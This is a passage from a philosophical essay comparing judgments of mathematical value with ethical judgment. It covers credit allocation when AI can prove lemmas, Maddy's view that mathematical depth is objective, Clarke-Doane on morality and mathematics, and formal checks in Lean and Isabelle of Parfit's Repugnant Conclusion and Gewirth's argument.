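Mathematical feedback also involves judgment. Arana points out that results on conic sections filled nineteenth-century textbooks but later lost their importance because algebraic geometry absorbed them. The importance of Artin's law is therefore partly a matter of judgment, even though mathematicians can prove that it contains the Legendre symbol as a special case. Ethics has few provable facts like this that bear on a value judgment.

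Misjudging the value of a piece of mathematics also rarely wrongs anyone. A mathematician who dismissed the Legendre symbol in 1800 missed an opportunity but did not mistreat anyone.

The largest difference between the two kinds of judgment is the one Kant drew between commands that depend on a person's goals and commands that do not. "Use the product definition of a prime if you want unique factorization" depends on a goal, so a person with no interest in factorization can ignore it, but a torturer can't escape the demand to stop by explaining that he has other goals. Philippa Foot challenged this contrast in 1972, arguing that moral demands may also depend on what people care about. If she was right, the two kinds of judgment are more alike than they seem.

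### Credit and training

Some decisions in mathematics are ethical in the ordinary sense, because they determine how people treat one another. Credit is the clearest case, since it affects who gets a job. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. People would get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility for the result.

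Guo's rule may identify the contributions that are now scarce, but it could also treat some people unfairly. A student might spend two years on a lemma and finish it a month after a new model becomes able to prove it. Under Guo's rule, the student would get no credit for the lemma. The student can object that the standard changed after the work was done, and this objection holds even if Guo is right about which work is now valuable. Braverman's essay also separates the value of a proof from the effort a person put into it.

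A petition warned that mathematicians proving the same results as an AI system "may be forced to abruptly abort these research projects". In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026), a postdoc, asks who would be forcing them. He argues that many such complaints arise because the incentives mathematicians have set up don't match the values they profess, so they are blaming AI companies for something that is their own job to fix. This is a persuasive criticism of the profession, but a postdoc cannot change hiring rules alone, so the responsibility belongs mostly to the people who sit on hiring committees.

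Klowden and Tao think the murky origins of AI training data raise ethical questions. They compare these to the more gruesome question of whether doctors may use data from the horrific experiments on prisoners in the Second World War. A mathematician who uses an AI system may benefit from work whose authors never agreed to its use in training.

Training students involves similar obligations. A supervisor who suggests a thesis problem that AI may solve first risks the student's career. Teachers also decide what to pass on. Bessis says that the intuitive side of mathematics never made it into the curriculum because it looks soft and subjective beside official proofs, so students have to pick it up elsewhere. Philosophers have begun to study unfairness in who gets heard, and *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026) lists recent work on exclusion and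 "epistemic injustice" in mathematics.

These questions are easy to confuse with questions about mathematical value. Juhász, writing on Proofs and Prompts, admits fearing for mathematicians' jobs but complains that recent statements often conflate this fear with the aims of research and the value of mathematics in education. A theorem can be deep even if its discovery puts people out of work, and an unimportant theorem can still deserve correct attribution.

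### Beauty and the choice of scientific theories

Aesthetic judgment might be a better comparison than ethics, since it also involves weighing several values without a formula, and nobody has a duty to like a painting. The comparison fits the choice between two proofs of the same theorem particularly well. In *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty*, Blåsjö describes one school of thought that starts from the mathematician's subjective experience. On that approach, two people can respond differently to a proof without either being mistaken.

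Judgments of fruitfulness differ from judgments of beauty. Taking pleasure in a definition does not make it fruitful if it never helps anyone prove anything. Mathematicians also accept fruitful definitions they find ugly. And someone who has never studied ideals can reasonably believe a number theorist who says they are fruitful, whereas it would be odd to call a painting beautiful without having seen it.

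Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists choose theories fits definitions and methods better. In a 1973 lecture, he named five values that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that these guide a choice without determining it, because people can interpret or weigh them differently. For example, calculating a planet's position took about as much work in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's. But Copernicus's system needed only one circle per planet to explain the planets' motions in outline, while Ptolemy's needed two. Whether it was simpler depended on which kind of simplicity an astronomer meant. Mathlib's definition of a limit is likewise simple for a library but not for a student.

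Kuhn's comparison also allows for later feedback and involves no unconditional demands, but it has two weak points. Observations limit what scientists can accept, while a new definition may have only a few familiar examples to match. Scientists also broadly share the aim of describing nature correctly, whereas Gowers's problem-solvers and theory-builders disagree about what mathematics is for.

### Is mathematical value assigned or discovered?

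In his essay of December 2026, Braverman treats choosing aims as part of a mathematician's job. He says mathematicians used to rely on familiar criteria for most judgments of value. A lemma mattered if it helped towards an established goal or overcame a notorious obstacle. Machines can now overcome the obstacles, so he wants mathematicians to decide openly which questions are worth discussing. He thinks those who prize understanding, competition, joy, education or applications should make their case, and the community should decide how to combine these values. AI can help to explore and evaluate the options, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". In his view, people are the reference point for what matters, so no improvement in AI could change this.

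Maddy defended a nearly opposite view in her 2011 book *Defending the Axioms*. Her main example is the continuum hypothesis. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, meaning that they can't be paired off one to one. The hypothesis is that no collection of real numbers has a size between the two. Set theorists can neither prove nor refute it from the standard axioms, so some look for new axioms that would settle it.

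Set theorists cannot prove a new axiom from the old ones, so they defend it by what it achieves. According to Leng's *Critical Review of Penelope Maddy, Defending the Axioms*, they argue that the axiom is fruitful, unifies different areas or explains known facts. Maddy groups these virtues together as mathematical depth and holds that depth is objective, so there may be a single right way to extend the axioms. In her words, sets "mark off a mathematically rich vein within the indiscriminate network of logical possibilities". She thinks this holds whether or not we say that sets exist, a question she believes has no determinate answer.

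If mathematical depth is objective, the whole mathematical community could be wrong about it, and an AI system could in principle detect it better than people do. If people instead assign value themselves, a system can predict or influence their choices but cannot correct them.

Each view explains something the other has trouble with. Mathematicians could vote to treasure Hardy's puzzle-column fact about 8712 and 9801, but the vote would not make it useful for proving theorems about primes. But no theorem shows that people should care about primes. A natural compromise is that people choose their aims and then discover which ideas serve those aims. Maddy would not accept this as it stands, because she thinks the facts about depth shape mathematicians' goals in the first place.

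Incurvati and Smith, in their review *Defending the Axioms*, test that claim with an imaginary country called Fefermania. Its topologists and algebraists work just as ours do and prize the same deep connections. But those interested in foundations want the weakest axioms that support everyone else's work, and they regard extravagant set theories as a game. If Maddy recommended stronger axioms because of their depth, the Fefermanians could reply that they value economy as well as depth. Incurvati and Smith conclude that depth is too "malleable" to make the choice of axioms objective.

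The example is effective against Maddy's use of depth to choose axioms. It is much weaker as evidence that people assign depth, because the two countries agree about which results in algebra and topology are deep.

Tiles, in another review titled *Defending the Axioms*, objects more broadly that Maddy's account of objectivity relies on mathematicians' own sense of what is important, which training and social conditions helped to form. Alchemists and astrologers also had a well-grounded sense that their disciplines were objective. Maddy could answer that mathematicians do prove theorems with the definitions they call fruitful, whereas alchemists never made the gold they promised. But this does not show that the theorems matter, and many mathematicians take little interest in set theory. As Arana notes, depth measured by consequences can be objective only if the importance of those consequences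 is too.

### Clarke-Doane on morality and mathematics

Philosophers have usually compared ethics with mathematical truth rather than mathematical value. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that a moral mistake is like adding 5, 7 and 9 and getting 34 because you began with 5 + 7 = 25, except that it is much harder to convince the person who made it. Gilbert Harman objected in 1977 that physicists need mathematics to explain their observations, but nobody seems to need moral principles to explain what they observe. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, quotes both and argues that both get the comparison wrong. He says our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident or provable than our moral beliefs, because proofs start from axioms, and that they have no better claim to empirical support.

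He locates the difference elsewhere, by separating realism from objectivity, which people often treat as one idea. In the Columbia News interview *Philosophy Professor Untangles Thorny Matters in His New Book*, he explained that realism about a subject is the view that it has facts that hold whatever anyone believes, while objectivity means that when two people disagree, only one of them can be right.

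Euclid's parallel postulate implies that through a point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to it. In other consistent geometries, there is no such parallel or more than one. All these geometries are legitimate as pure mathematics, so people who seem to disagree about the postulate can both be right about different structures. Clarke-Doane thinks we can treat disputes about the axioms of set theory in the same way.

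This approach cannot settle questions about what to do. Suppose there were two equally real kinds of goodness, and only one permitted lying to the murderer. Even if you knew all the facts about both, you would still have to decide what to say. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions require a single answer, and that this is possible only because they are not about facts.

This distinction applies to the two definitions of a prime. Among the numbers a + b√−5, the number 2 cannot be factored further, and it also lacks the product property. Both statements are true and do not conflict. Which property deserves the name "prime" is a question about what to do, and a library's maintainers have to settle it. The same is true of which conjecture a student should work on and which paper a journal should print. A community has more freedom, since one mathematician can study Ramsey numbers while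 another works on the Langlands program.

On this account, the judgments that a kernel leaves open are more like moral judgments than like theorems. But Clarke-Doane groups aesthetics and prudence (reasoning about one's own interests) with morality. The open judgments therefore resemble practical judgments in general, and choosing a definition, like choosing a career, need not be a moral matter.

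### A moral argument that Lean can check

Lean can check a moral argument once someone has written down its premises. An example from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* involves three populations. Numbers represent how well people's lives go, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
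| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 at 75 | 1,500 | 75 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because the first ten people are no worse off and the extra ten have lives worth living. B seems at least as good as A+, because its total and average are higher and everyone is equal. It follows that B is at least as good as A, provided that the relation is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one comparison to the next. In Lean, with A′ for A+ and R x y for "x is at least as good as y", the argument is:

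```
theorem b_vs_a {Pop : Type} (R : Pop → Pop → Prop) (A A' B : Pop)
    (trans : ∀ x y z, R x y → R y z → R x z)
    (h1 : R A' A) (h2 : R B A') : R B A :=
  trans B A' A h2 h1
```

The last line is the whole proof. The welfare numbers do not appear anywhere, and the theorem would be just as valid if R meant "at least as tall as". All the moral content is in the premises h1, h2 and trans.

If similar premises hold for populations of every size and welfare level, we can repeat the argument. Each round doubles the number of people and multiplies their welfare by 0.75. After 16 rounds there are 655,360 people, each with a welfare of about 1, and the premises imply that this population is at least as good as the original ten people at 100. More rounds give ever larger populations whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

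Lean can confirm every round, but it cannot identify which premise to reject, if any. Philosophers have tried every option:

- **Reject the first premise.** Someone who cares about average welfare can say that A+ is worse than A, since the average falls from 100 to 70. But suppose ten people live in torment at −100. Adding ten more at −90 raises the average to −95, and few people would call that an improvement.
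- **Reject the second premise.** Someone may think that the best lives contain something that no number of lesser lives can replace. They then have to explain why B is worse than A+ although it is more equal and has a higher average.
- **Reject transitivity.** This blocks the argument, but it leaves no ordinary ranking of the three populations from best to worst.
- **Accept the conclusion.** Those who think that only total welfare matters do this, and blame our intuitions about very large numbers.

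According to Leng, mathematicians accept the conclusion of a valid deduction from the standard axioms, while a philosopher can properly ask why anyone should believe the premises. Mathematicians have faced strange conclusions too. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians kept the axiom because it is useful. Anyone who dislikes it can study mathematics without it, but a government choosing a population policy can't adopt both answers.

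### What formalizing Gewirth's argument settled

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that moral demands bind everyone who acts, whatever their goals. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* traces the argument to his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
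3. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them.
5. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Alan Gewirth's argument has met "widespread scepticism", according to *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012). Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) encoded it in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*. They mention proposals to use Gewirth's theory to limit the impact of artificial general intelligence.

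Their annotated code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, defines a right in terms of interference. A person has a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with their having it. The premises that Gewirth stated did not suffice to derive this, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added others that they took to be implicit. The two that matter most for the fourth step are:

- If something is possible, and is good for an agent as a matter of definition, then it ought to be the case.
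- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.

The fourth step follows. My freedom and well-being are good for me by definition, so I ought to have them. So it ought to be possible for me to have them. Interference makes this impossible, so nobody ought to interfere with them. By the definition, I have a right to them.

Isabelle accepted the proof. A program called Nitpick also showed that the premises are consistent, by finding a model with one individual and two possible worlds in which they are all true. The model needs the second world because the premises require that a person could have freedom and well-being and could also lack them. This one-person model rules out a contradiction, but it is no evidence that the premises are true of a world with many people.

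In April 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger version, in which every agent must accept that all agents have the right. The first version showed that every agent must claim it for themselves. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller emphasize that the step from "I" to everyone uses only logic and no universal moral principle, as Gewirth had required.

That is true of the step itself, but the first added premise is already general. The code states it for every individual, and its "ought" is not relative to any particular person. To accept it, I have to accept that your freedom ought to be the case because it is good for you. An egoist denies this, and the formal proof gives them no reason to change their mind.

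The formalization therefore showed that the conclusion follows from the stated premises and that those premises do not contradict one another. It also showed sceptics which premises to challenge. It did not settle whether the premises are true, or whether the code captures what Gewirth meant by "good" and "right". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the first added premise the weakest they had found so far, so someone may yet derive the same conclusion from a premise that an egoist would find harder to reject.
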